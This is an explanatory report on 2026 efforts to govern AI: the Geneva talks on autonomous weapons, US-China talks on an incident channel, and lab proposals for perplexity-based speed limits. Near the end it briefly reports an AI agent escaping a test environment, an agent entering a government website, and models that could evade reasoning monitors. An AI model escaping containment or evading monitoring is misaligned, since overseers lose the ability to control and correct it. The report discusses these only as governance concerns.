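The expert group recommended that the CCW's Review Conference endorse its elements and decide by consensus what to do next. By September, 76 states, including 70 of the CCW's 128 parties, wanted to start negotiating a binding treaty. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for negotiations at the conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November. During the week, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported negotiations or were open to them.

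That was not enough to overcome the consensus rule. The conference ended on 21 November after a night of talks and gave the expert group a mandate to "elaborate" an instrument in 2027 and 2028. States will decide whether it should be binding only after they have drafted it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

Reports differ on who was to blame. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) names Russia, while JURIST and the Singaporean broadcaster CNA (*Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026) name both Russia and the United States. The consensus rule makes it impossible to divide the responsibility between them, because once one country has objected, another that shares its objection can keep quiet and avoid some of the criticism.

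The result was close to what the United States had asked for in September, when, according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, its delegation wanted a mandate of several years, more sessions and specialised subgroups. Russia saw no convincing case for new restrictions but wanted the talks to stay in the CCW. Austria had warned that another mandate to deliberate would settle nothing. The campaigners did gain something, since the group must now produce an instrument rather than just a list of elements. Switzerland, which presided over the conference, called this a "significant step forward", but the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

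Supporters of a treaty could get around the veto on starting negotiations. Under Article 8 of the CCW, any party can propose a new protocol, and the UN must call a conference if a majority agrees. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) puts that majority at 65 parties, fewer than the 70 that wanted negotiations in September. But under the same article, the conference must adopt a protocol the same way states adopted the CCW itself, which was by consensus in 1980. Opponents could use that clause to veto the finished protocol.

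Many governments also hesitate to go ahead without Russia and the United States. South Africa, which supports negotiations, warned against moving the subject outside the convention, and South Korea wanted every major state involved. The landmine campaigners faced the same choice in 1996 and found a government willing to host separate talks. By early December 2026, no government had offered to host separate talks on autonomous weapons.

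### Votes in the General Assembly

No country can veto a General Assembly resolution, so the votes there show governments' positions more clearly than the Geneva talks do. The figures below are for the full Assembly's votes on autonomous weapons resolutions. The 156 votes that Stop Killer Robots reported for 2025 came from an earlier vote in the First Committee.

| Year | For | Against | Abstained | Who changed sides |
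|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | First resolution on the subject; Russia and India voted against |
| 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | India moved to abstention and North Korea to opposition; Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states stopped voting in favour and abstained |
| 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | The United States moved from support to opposition, and Israel from abstention to opposition |

The resolutions differed somewhat from year to year. The first requested a report on governments' views, the second arranged two days of consultations in New York, and the third urged the expert group to finish its work. A government may therefore have changed its vote because the text was different, because its views had changed, or both.

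The countries that began to abstain in 2024 were Ukraine, which was fighting a war in which drones had become essential, and some of the states most afraid of a Russian attack. They included four of the five countries that later left the landmine treaty. The threat from Russia was enough to make their diplomats cautious, so the change does not imply that their generals campaigned for it.

The White House, rather than the military, explains the recent hardening of the American position, although defence officials probably explain the country's long resistance to a treaty. Under Joe Biden, the United States opposed a binding treaty but voted for the resolutions, and joined Australia, Canada, Japan and others in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons. Under Donald Trump, it voted against even a resolution that encouraged more talks, though the Pentagon had much the same weapons programmes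 in 2025 as in 2024.

The Assembly treats other military uses of AI separately. In December 2024 it adopted its first resolution on the subject by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea against. A second resolution in 2025 arranged informal exchanges in Geneva for 2026. These resolutions attract broad support partly because the Assembly asks governments only to share their views.

### The REAIM summits

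The Netherlands and South Korea started the REAIM summits so that defence ministries could discuss AI outside the UN. Participating governments range from US allies to developing countries without a large arms industry, though Russia was not invited to the first summit.

| Summit | States that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Endorsed | Endorsed |
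| Seoul, September 2024 | 61 of more than 90 attending | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 of 85 attending | Did not endorse | Did not endorse |

The "call to action" from The Hague was general enough for both great powers to accept. It invited governments to write national strategies and said that people must remain responsible for the use of military AI. The Seoul "blueprint" gave more detail on risks and on keeping people involved in decisions to use nuclear weapons. At A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles, including clear chains of command, risk assessments, tests and training.

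None of the texts was binding, so the drop in support can't be due to fear of legal obligations alone. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but don't want to restrict themselves while their rivals remain free. This explains why a state would be reluctant to accept strict rules, but the principles at A Coruña mostly described what a competent army would do anyway. The Trump administration's dislike of international rules on AI better explains the American refusal. China didn't fully explain its own decision in public.

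The summits show that giving defence ministries their own forum doesn't guarantee their governments' agreement. As the texts became more specific, the two countries with the most advanced military AI stopped endorsing them.

### Who writes and who blocks

The chair wrote most of the Geneva text, but states gave him plenty of material. In 2023, Argentina, the Philippines and twelve other states submitted a complete draft protocol, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2023 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. In 2025, eleven European states, including France and Germany, wrote a paper on the "human element".

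Transcripts identify speakers by country and seldom by ministry, so the role of defence lawyers and officers is hard to trace. The arguments are better evidence of their influence. Delegations disputed whether "shall" creates an obligation and whether "explainability" is an agreed term in the laws of war, questions that military lawyers deal with at home. The American wording on judgement matches the Pentagon's directive almost exactly, so the Pentagon probably had a large say in the US position, though the State Department leads the delegation.

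Technical talks also favour countries with many specialists. A ministry with dozens of lawyers can send someone to every subgroup, while a small mission may have one person for the whole convention. The United States asked for more sessions and for subgroups on particular legal questions. Panama, whose diplomats cover many disarmament meetings, wanted at most five days a year if the group was only going to continue as before.

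Outsiders also have limited access to the talks. In March 2026 civil society groups could not attend the two evenings of informal consultations, according to Varella. On 3 September the chair again moved the most disputed paragraphs, on human control, to an informal evening session. Delegates may bargain more easily in private, but nobody outside the room can then fully trace who changed the text.

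The ICRC has more standing than the campaigners because governments gave it a role in the Geneva Conventions. It proposes exact legal wording. Its president, Mirjana Spoljaric, was able to take the argument to the Security Council three days after the Review Conference, in a speech published as *ICRC president* (Spoljaric, 2026). Readers can test the ICRC's influence against its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (ICRC, 2026), which it sent to governments in August.

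| What the ICRC asked for in August | Result in September |
|---|---|
| Keep the definition | Kept, after further changes |
| Keep the requirement for human judgement and control | Kept, with weaker wording |
| Keep the rules on predictability, reliability and explainability | Removed |
| Ban autonomous weapons that target people | Not in the July draft, and opponents then cut the text further |
| Allow attacks only on objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships | In earlier drafts, but removed before July |

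The details of the last request matter because a civilian bus can become a lawful target only while it is carrying soldiers. An autonomous weapon might recognise the bus but fail to detect that the soldiers had got off. A tank, by contrast, remains a military object whoever is inside it.

Stop Killer Robots has been most useful in counting and organising support. It recorded each new state that backed negotiations, which made it harder for opponents to claim that states were evenly split. It also ran side events, including one with investors in September 2026. By then, its central phrase, "meaningful human control", was losing support. UNODA lists an event that week, held by the peace group PEACEMOMO and a German political foundation, whose title mentioned "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

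The frontier labs stayed away, but Anthropic affected the debate indirectly. In its dispute with the Pentagon, it called its own models too unreliable to run autonomous weapons, which gave campaigners an example they could cite. If the labs had brought their test results to Geneva, they might have helped to defend the clause on reliability, but they would also have had to explain their defence contracts.

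### Do armed forces always resist limits?

In several cases, armed forces wanted limits or wrote them themselves, although the record in Geneva might suggest otherwise.

One reason is **reliability**. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen. The Patriot system could identify and engage targets largely by itself, and its operators had learned to trust it. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that operators have more control. Commanders have a strong interest in reliability, since a weapon that misidentifies its target may kill their own side.

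Armed forces also want commanders to keep control of weapons. An officer who can't predict a weapon's behaviour can't plan around it and may have to answer for what it does. Under a 2012 Pentagon directive, certain autonomous weapons needed senior officials' approval and realistic testing before use. The directive appeared months before Stop Killer Robots began its public campaign, so campaigners can't claim to have forced it. But it allows officials to approve almost any design, and the defence secretary can change it at any time.

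Armed forces may accept limits that their rivals also accept if this helps keep an incident from turning into a war, a goal known as **crisis stability**. In 1972 the American and Soviet navies negotiated an agreement on incidents at sea after years of dangerous manoeuvres and collisions. Admirals played a large part in the talks. Both navies kept their ships and weapons but agreed on signals, safe distances and regular meetings to discuss violations.

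Armed forces have occasionally accepted a ban on a whole type of weapon. In 1995 CCW states banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The Pentagon had opposed such a ban but changed its position that year. It gave up little, because the ban let armies keep lasers for aiming and measuring distances. Autonomous weapons are much harder to ban now that Ukraine and other countries consider them useful in war.

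These examples suggest that a defence establishment is most likely to accept a limit if it can interpret the rule itself, or if its rivals must follow the same rule and the rule doesn't restrict useful weapons. This helps explain why states removed reliability from the Geneva text even though no army wants an unreliable weapon. A ministry can set its own standard for tests and keep the results secret, but once the standard is in an international text, other governments may ask for evidence that the ministry's weapons meet it.

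The pattern is the same for nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France have said that people will remain in control of decisions to use them, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on the same principle in November 2024. Yet the United States and Russia voted against the resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems that the General Assembly adopted in 2025.

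## Who negotiates between the United States and China?

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, the Chinese vice-premier responsible for the economy, led their countries' talks on AI in 2026. Neither works for a frontier lab, a civil society organisation or a defence establishment. Presidents Trump and Xi, who approved the results at three meetings, don't belong to any of these groups either, although each commands his country's armed forces. The talks produced a channel for reporting AI incidents, a regular dialogue, and an understanding on military AI that Bessent described on television.

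### From Beijing to Shenzhen

Trump and Xi discussed AI during Trump's state visit to Beijing from 13 to 15 May. They agreed to launch intergovernmental talks on it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They also created a Board of Trade and a Board of Investment. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May presented the visit as a set of deals for American workers, farmers and industry.

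Anthropic announced Mythos, its model for cybersecurity work, a month before the Beijing summit. Chinese officials at first suspected American hype, according to Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the summit. The officials then began to worry that American companies would keep such models from China while Chinese telecom networks remained open to attack.

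On 20 September, Bessent and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met He and China's trade negotiator, Li Chenggang, in New York. JPMorgan lent them rooms at its headquarters but took no part in the talks. Bessent proposed that each government tell the other about AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events, and described this as a channel for communication rather than a treaty. Greer said the talks excluded export controls on AI chips and the machines that make them. According to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), those controls were the subject Beijing had most consistently wanted to reopen.

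Xi arrived in Washington three days later. After the visit, both governments announced the incident channel and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two texts, which are almost identical. But the Americans wrote "Super Intelligence" and the Chinese wrote "AI", even though the White House had announced that both leaders would use the new term.

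Neither government explained what would count as an incident. The channel might cover a case like the July break-in at Hugging Face, or only an attack on a power grid. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it wasn't clear what the two sides would have to tell each other.

Bessent was more specific on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said he expected the two countries to compare how they test advanced models before release and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". He also warned against illusions about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story reprinted by ChinaTechNews.

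Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes. He called this one of the main achievements of Trump's trip, as Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports.

### What each government confirmed

| Point | American account | Chinese account | In both governments' written texts? |
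|---|---|---|---|
| A dialogue on risks and benefits | Next exchange "by November 2026" | Next exchange "in November 2026" | Yes |
| A channel for AI incidents | Agreed | Agreed | Yes |
| Joint work against the misuse of AI | Not in the September text on AI | Agreed, according to the foreign minister, Wang Yi | No |
| Comparing tests of new models | Bessent expected it | Not in the September text or the Shenzhen readout | No |
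| People involved in major military decisions | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi said AI must always stay under human control, without mentioning the military | No |

Wang gave reporters his account after the Washington visit, according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). He also said the two countries should use their respective strengths rather than guard against each other, which sounds like a complaint about chip controls.

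Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting. Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks, and they agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. The account doesn't mention a session of the AI dialogue, though both governments had promised one for that month. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested in September that the leaders' meeting might be the promised session. If so, the dialogue did not yet exist separately from the summits.

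None of the five points includes a way to check compliance. This matters less for the incident channel than it would for a limit on weapons, because a government that receives a warning can often investigate the problem itself. But it can't tell how many incidents the other side has kept quiet about.

### What the Shenzhen understanding covers

Bessent described the understanding in three ways in the same interview. He first applied it to "any military decisions". He then said that AI shouldn't be autonomous "for major military actions", and finally that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

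The first version would cover a drone's choice of target. The last would let a general order an operation and leave every target in it to software, because a person had been involved in the launch. Even the broadest version requires only that people be "involved", and an officer who approves whatever the computer suggests would meet that requirement. "Involved" is a weaker word than "control", which diplomats had spent years arguing about in Geneva.

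The closest precedent is from November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. That statement was narrower, covering one decision about one kind of weapon, but it was clearer. The White House published it in writing, and the official Chinese summary included the same point. It also had no way to check compliance, and both countries could accept it easily because neither wanted a computer to start a nuclear war.

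If both governments confirmed the Shenzhen understanding in writing, it would go further than the Lima statement, because armed forces already use AI in conventional war. Until then, it is best treated as evidence of what the American government is willing to say in public. It probably doesn't constrain the Pentagon much. A spoken understanding doesn't change American law, so it doesn't affect the military's contracts for "any lawful use" of AI, and the Pentagon's own directive already requires human judgement over the use of force.

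Bessent's interview also came at an odd time, the day before the Geneva weapons conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty, partly because of American objections. The two positions are compatible if the Trump administration accepts the principle of human involvement but doesn't want other countries to define it or hold the United States to it.

### Why finance and trade officials lead

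Under Biden, security officials and diplomats ran the talks. Officials from the White House National Security Council and the State Department met a delegation led by China's foreign ministry in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments held no second round before Biden left office.

Trump's government added AI to talks that were already working. Bessent and He had been negotiating over tariffs since May 2025, knew each other and had their leaders' trust. China also treated the September discussion of AI as part of its economic and trade consultations, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). The two countries' strongest means of pressure on each other are economic too. The United States restricts sales of advanced chips, and China restricts exports of rare earths, metals that many electronic products and weapons need.

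The Treasury has also gained power over AI at home, where it helps lead the early-access scheme for new models. Bessent is to chair the Board of Investment, which could let the Treasury influence which Chinese technologies count as too sensitive for the American market. Cory Combs of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina collection that the Treasury takes national security seriously but is less likely than other agencies to dismiss the benefits of Chinese investment.

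Finance officials are used to planning for sudden shocks, so an alert system for AI suits them. It also suits a government that rejects international regulation, since a warning doesn't restrict what American companies may build. Before the New York talks, Nikkei reported that the Americans wanted to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of AI agents, and to have labs in both countries share information about threats.

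The economic officials said much less about the pace of AI development, surveillance or human rights. They also left out the chips, which probably made the incident channel possible because neither side had to give way on its hardest dispute. But the omission would make an agreement to limit the most capable models much harder to write. Such models need huge numbers of advanced chips, so inspectors would probably have to count the chips or monitor how companies use them.

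The two governments discuss AI alongside trade, so a tariff dispute could interrupt the safety talks. The tariff truce was due to end on 10 November, but the leaders extended it by two months in Washington. Just after the Shenzhen meeting, CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips and an unfinished tariff deal among the threats to better relations. The link with trade can also help keep the AI talks going, because a government that walked out would lose more than the AI dialogue.

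Economic officials don't agree on everything. Bessent had voiced differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over chip restrictions, though he played them down after Shenzhen. Lee describes a similar division in China, between officials who want American chips to speed up AI development and "security hawks" who fear dependence on them. The United States had approved sales of the H200, a powerful but not top-level Nvidia chip, but Beijing was holding them up.

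### Where companies appear

Business leaders attended the summits but took no formal part in the talks. Elon Musk and Lei Jun, the head of the Chinese phone maker Xiaomi, were at the state banquet in Beijing (WOKV, 2026). Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, attended both the Beijing and Washington summits. Nvidia sells chips, and Musk's businesses include a car factory in Shanghai as well as a frontier AI lab, so Huang's and Musk's attendance is at least as much evidence of an interest in trade as in AI safety.

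It also didn't get Nvidia everything the company wanted. Huang had argued publicly for selling more to China. After Shenzhen, the H200 was still the most advanced chip Chinese customers could buy with a licence, and Bessent said Trump had taken a "very firm line". Chinese customers also weren't ordering many H200s. Measured by preference attainment, the two summits brought Nvidia little, although it had already gained permission to sell the H200.

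The frontier labs affected the talks more through what their models did. Lee thinks Mythos helped create the momentum for an AI discussion in May. That is structural power, because Anthropic changed what the two governments worried about without having a seat at the talks. By contrast, Sam Altman asked the Security Council for fast incident reports three days after Bessent had proposed them.

The labs will matter more if the channel comes into use. A government can warn another only about dangers it knows of, so Washington's warnings could depend on whether a lab chooses to tell the government what it has found. In China, where companies have less room to refuse the state, the bigger doubt is whether the government would pass the information on to the United States.

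### The separate military talks

The two armed forces have their own talks, which continued throughout the autumn. Officers and defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss communication in a crisis. Cynthia Carras, the Pentagon's principal director for China, led the American side, and Senior Colonel Wang Wei led the Chinese side. They discussed extra channels and quicker ways to get in touch, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026), which is based on a Pentagon statement. The Chinese defence ministry gave a similar account in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026).

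Neither account mentions AI. Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks* (2026) reports the Chinese defence ministry's summary of talks on safety at sea and in the air, which the two militaries held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November. That summary doesn't mention AI either. These statements are too short to rule out that the officials discussed AI in private. While the Shanghai talks were under way, a treasury secretary was announcing limits on how armed forces use AI.

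China's foreign ministry also said in September that the two sides would sign a memorandum on military crisis communications, which could also help with incidents involving AI. If a drone controlled by software came too close to a ship, the navies would need to find out quickly whether anyone had ordered it to. Officials might be able to use either Bessent's incident channel or the military's lines, and the governments haven't explained which one they should use.

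The military could still have influenced the wording, because the word "major" would suit any defence ministry that wanted to automate smaller actions. But that is only a guess, and Bessent may have been speaking loosely.

### Unofficial meetings of experts

Scientists, retired officials and think tanks from both countries have met unofficially for years. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing began a dialogue on AI and national security in 2019. Since 2023, the International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together scientists including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, a Chinese winner of the Turing Award. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines such as a ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval.

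These meetings let people test a proposal that an official couldn't raise without appearing to endorse it. They can also continue when governments stop talking. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* (2026) presents an American and a Chinese view of what the two countries could do about acceptable uses of AI in national security. Participants in an October discussion at Brookings considered practical ways to run the new official dialogue, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

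Experts have covered most of the subjects on the official agenda, including incidents, testing and human control. This overlap is a reason to take their work seriously, but it doesn't prove that Bessent or He used it. Chinese participants in expert meetings seldom stray far from official policy, and the Americans are often people who served in earlier administrations. Bengio's scientific standing may give him access to officials in both capitals, but a proposal still needs the support of someone in government.

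### Is the channel a first step?

The sceptics have plenty of evidence. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, and after the September summit he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve the American lead. In the same interview where he announced the understanding on human involvement, Bessent said that American labs had to stay ahead of "dangerous" Chinese models. Some Americans think their country should extend its lead before it agrees to any limits. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that the disputes over AI chips and export controls were still unresolved.

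Before the Washington summit, the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) advised readers not to expect a slowdown from the two leaders but not to "count them out either". This was about right, since the two leaders created the channel without slowing AI down.

The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit that works on security risks, puts more emphasis on regular contact. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) note in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement, but argue that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis forces them to. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts as an attempt to make stability less dependent on the two presidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to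 set up a new AI safety*, 2026). Fudan University (2026) was also hopeful after the May summit, and thought AI had moved into a "more pragmatic framework".

History offers some support for both views. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, less than two months before they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty. The hotline didn't limit weapons or cause the treaty, which had been under negotiation for years. But it gave the leaders a faster way to ask each other what was going on, which they had badly needed during the Cuban missile crisis.

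The record between the United States and China is less encouraging. In August 2022, China cancelled several military talks after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In February 2023, its defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Channels existed both times, but China chose not to use them as a way to show anger. China might keep an AI channel run by finance officials open for longer than a military one, but its response to the first serious incident will be better evidence than any summit statement.

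### What other countries can do

Other countries are affected by these talks but take no part in them. The incident channel would not have helped Australia learn any sooner that an OpenAI agent had entered a government website, because neither the United States nor China has promised to warn other countries.

Middle powers, countries with some international influence but far less than the United States or China, have tried to avoid this position by working together. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, argued in Davos in January 2026 that countries like his would end up on the menu if they weren't at the table. He said Canada was cooperating on AI with other democracies so that it wouldn't have to choose between dominant powers and giant technology companies. Seven governments similarly joined together to push for a treaty on autonomous weapons, and Britain and France called for international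 standards at the Security Council. The United States opposed the British and French call, while China supported it in principle.

The American government has tried to keep such efforts small. It asked the G20, the group of large economies, not to govern AI, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). China has instead recruited partners, forming AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly developing ones, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) claimed that Washington wanted talks because it feared China was gaining an advantage. The worry about cyberattacks is a simpler explanation, though having many partners does give China some bargaining power.

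Some smaller economies have a lot of power because of their place in the AI chip supply chain. The most advanced AI chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan, which use machines that only the Dutch company ASML can make, and South Korean companies supply much of the memory. If Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea acted together, they could slow AI development in both the United States and China. But all three depend on the United States for their security. The Dutch government has restricted ASML's sales to China since 2019, largely under American pressure, so this power has mostly served the United States. Feifei Hung, another contributor to the DigiChina collection, warns that Taiwan could cause friction with the United States, its main protector, if it appeared to be hedging against it.

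Governments would find it easier to share information than to withhold machines. The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in 2025, and governments could use it to warn one another without waiting for the United States or China. They would still need American and Chinese labs to tell them what had gone wrong. Governments that control access to a large market have some leverage to require this, and the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents.

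## How would an agreement differ depending on which group shaped it?

Companies, campaigners and security thinkers have published proposals detailed enough to compare. The frontier labs would keep building AI, but more slowly and with more testing. Campaigners would ban the most dangerous AI and have an international body supervise the ban. The security thinkers rely less on promises and more on what rival states can do to each other, through sabotage or control over chips.

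Two company proposals appeared on 30 November 2026. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined American legislation to accompany the international measures Amodei had put to the Security Council. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities.

The two best-known appeals from campaigners, on red lines and on superintelligence, are short, but in 2025 Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted a whole treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. MIRI is a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone unless governments stop it.

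Defence establishments rarely publish such plans. The nearest substitute is *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written by three civilians. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which sold its services to the Pentagon.

| Proposal | What it limits | How others would check | Who may join | Military use | Who enforces it |
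|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | How fast AI can improve AI; use of AI to make biological weapons | Audits, and outside evaluators working inside the labs | All countries for narrow bans; democracies on pace, plus talks with China | Biological weapons only | National governments |
| Altman and Brockman | AI's capability relative to people's | Perplexity scores and evidence of safeguards | Frontier labs | Not in either of its two principles | Nobody named |
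| Red-lines appeal | Uses and behaviours that governments have yet to define | Methods that outsiders can audit | All governments | Several of the suggested red lines | An independent body set up by the parties |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | No method given | No rule given | No exemption | Nobody named |
| MIRI draft | Large training runs and research towards superintelligence | Tracking and inspection of chips | Any state, with the United States and China leading | The same training limits for armed forces | The parties, with a joint technical body |
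| *Superintelligence Strategy* | A state's bid to dominate others through AI | Mainly espionage | Nobody has to sign | No limits on ordinary military AI | Rival states, through sabotage |

Companies offer the least on military use. Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract over autonomous weapons, yet none of Amodei's five principles for legislation is about weapons. He may have left weapons out because Congress is unlikely to restrict the armed forces in a bill on commercial AI. But a treaty based on either company's proposal would leave autonomous weapons entirely to the Geneva talks.

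### Perplexity as a speed limit

OpenAI's limits need a measure of capability that competing labs can share. Ordinary tests go out of date because new models soon get nearly everything right. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), therefore suggested perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability. Suppose the next four tokens in a test are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Multiplied together, these make 1/64. With four tokens, the perplexity is the fourth root of 64:

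64^(1/4) ≈ 2.83

The model's perplexity was 2.83, which means its average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice between 2.83 equally likely tokens. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, which is 1.04 here. A model that gave all four tokens a probability of 1/2 would be better, with a lower perplexity of 2 and a log-perplexity of 0.69.

*OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants a Speed Limit on AI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's scale and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki thinks abilities that could transform cybersecurity and mathematics began to emerge below 0.8. He expects more between 0.68 and 0.70, though he doesn't know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can understand and monitor AI well enough. That might require, for example, a replacement for today's monitors, which read a model's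 written reasoning.

Altman and Brockman added two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a lab could pass each limit only by showing it has enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman didn't set the first limit, choose anyone to check it or suggest a penalty.

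There may not be much time to settle those points. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. A drop from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the earlier pace and less than five months at the later one.

Four days after Altman and Brockman's essay, Anthropic's chief science officer published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He reported the company's scores and offered to work on shared measures, but he also raised three objections to a limit based on perplexity alone.

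The first is that perplexity measures only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. It misses reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks such as coding and gets feedback on the results. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same perplexity but scored 127 and 142.5 on a combined measure of capability, as 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports. GPT-4.5 had a better perplexity than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on perplexity would have stopped the weaker model first.

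Kaplan also thinks labs could cheat by changing their training so that the perplexity score gets worse while the model stays just as capable. Finally, he objects that labs would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

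OpenAI's figures support the first objection. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar perplexity scores. If labs had agreed in 2023 to go no further than GPT-4's score, they could still have made most of the progress of the next three years.

The labs' scores are also hard to compare. If a model gives the right word a probability of 1/4 and the word is one token, the log-perplexity per token is 1.39. If another lab's software splits the word into two tokens and its model gives each a probability of 1/2, the log-perplexity per token is 0.69, although the prediction of the whole word is equally good. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a careless comparison would put Anthropic's models closer to the limit, as Davidmanheim warned in *OpenAI proposes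 "common limits" for training, but* (2026).

Measuring the score per letter instead of per token would solve that problem. The labs would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI used its own code, which it is unlikely to give to a competitor.

Kaplan would keep perplexity as one measure among several, and Pachocki never proposed using it alone. Kaplan would also track how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These additions would make the limit harder to avoid but harder to check. An inspector with access to the model could recalculate its perplexity, but experts may disagree about how much AI speeds up research.

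### Do the labs' limits suit the labs?

Both companies recommend measures they already use. OpenAI has tracked perplexity for years, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee agents, and how the company divides its computing power. A smaller company would have to build similar systems before it could show it was complying.

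A fixed limit wouldn't simply preserve the current ranking, though, because the leading lab would reach it first and have to wait while its competitors caught up. It would lose some of its advantage in pretraining but keep its customers, its money and its skill at reinforcement learning. It could also use the wait to find better training methods, which *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) lists among Anthropic's concerns. It would then be ready to pull ahead once the limit was raised.

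The two companies' main reply is that a lab that is careful alone will fall behind its competitors. OpenAI reported that it had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a test environment, "at a real competitive cost". Shared limits would slow its competitors too. This is a good reason for shared rules, but it doesn't explain why the labs should write them.

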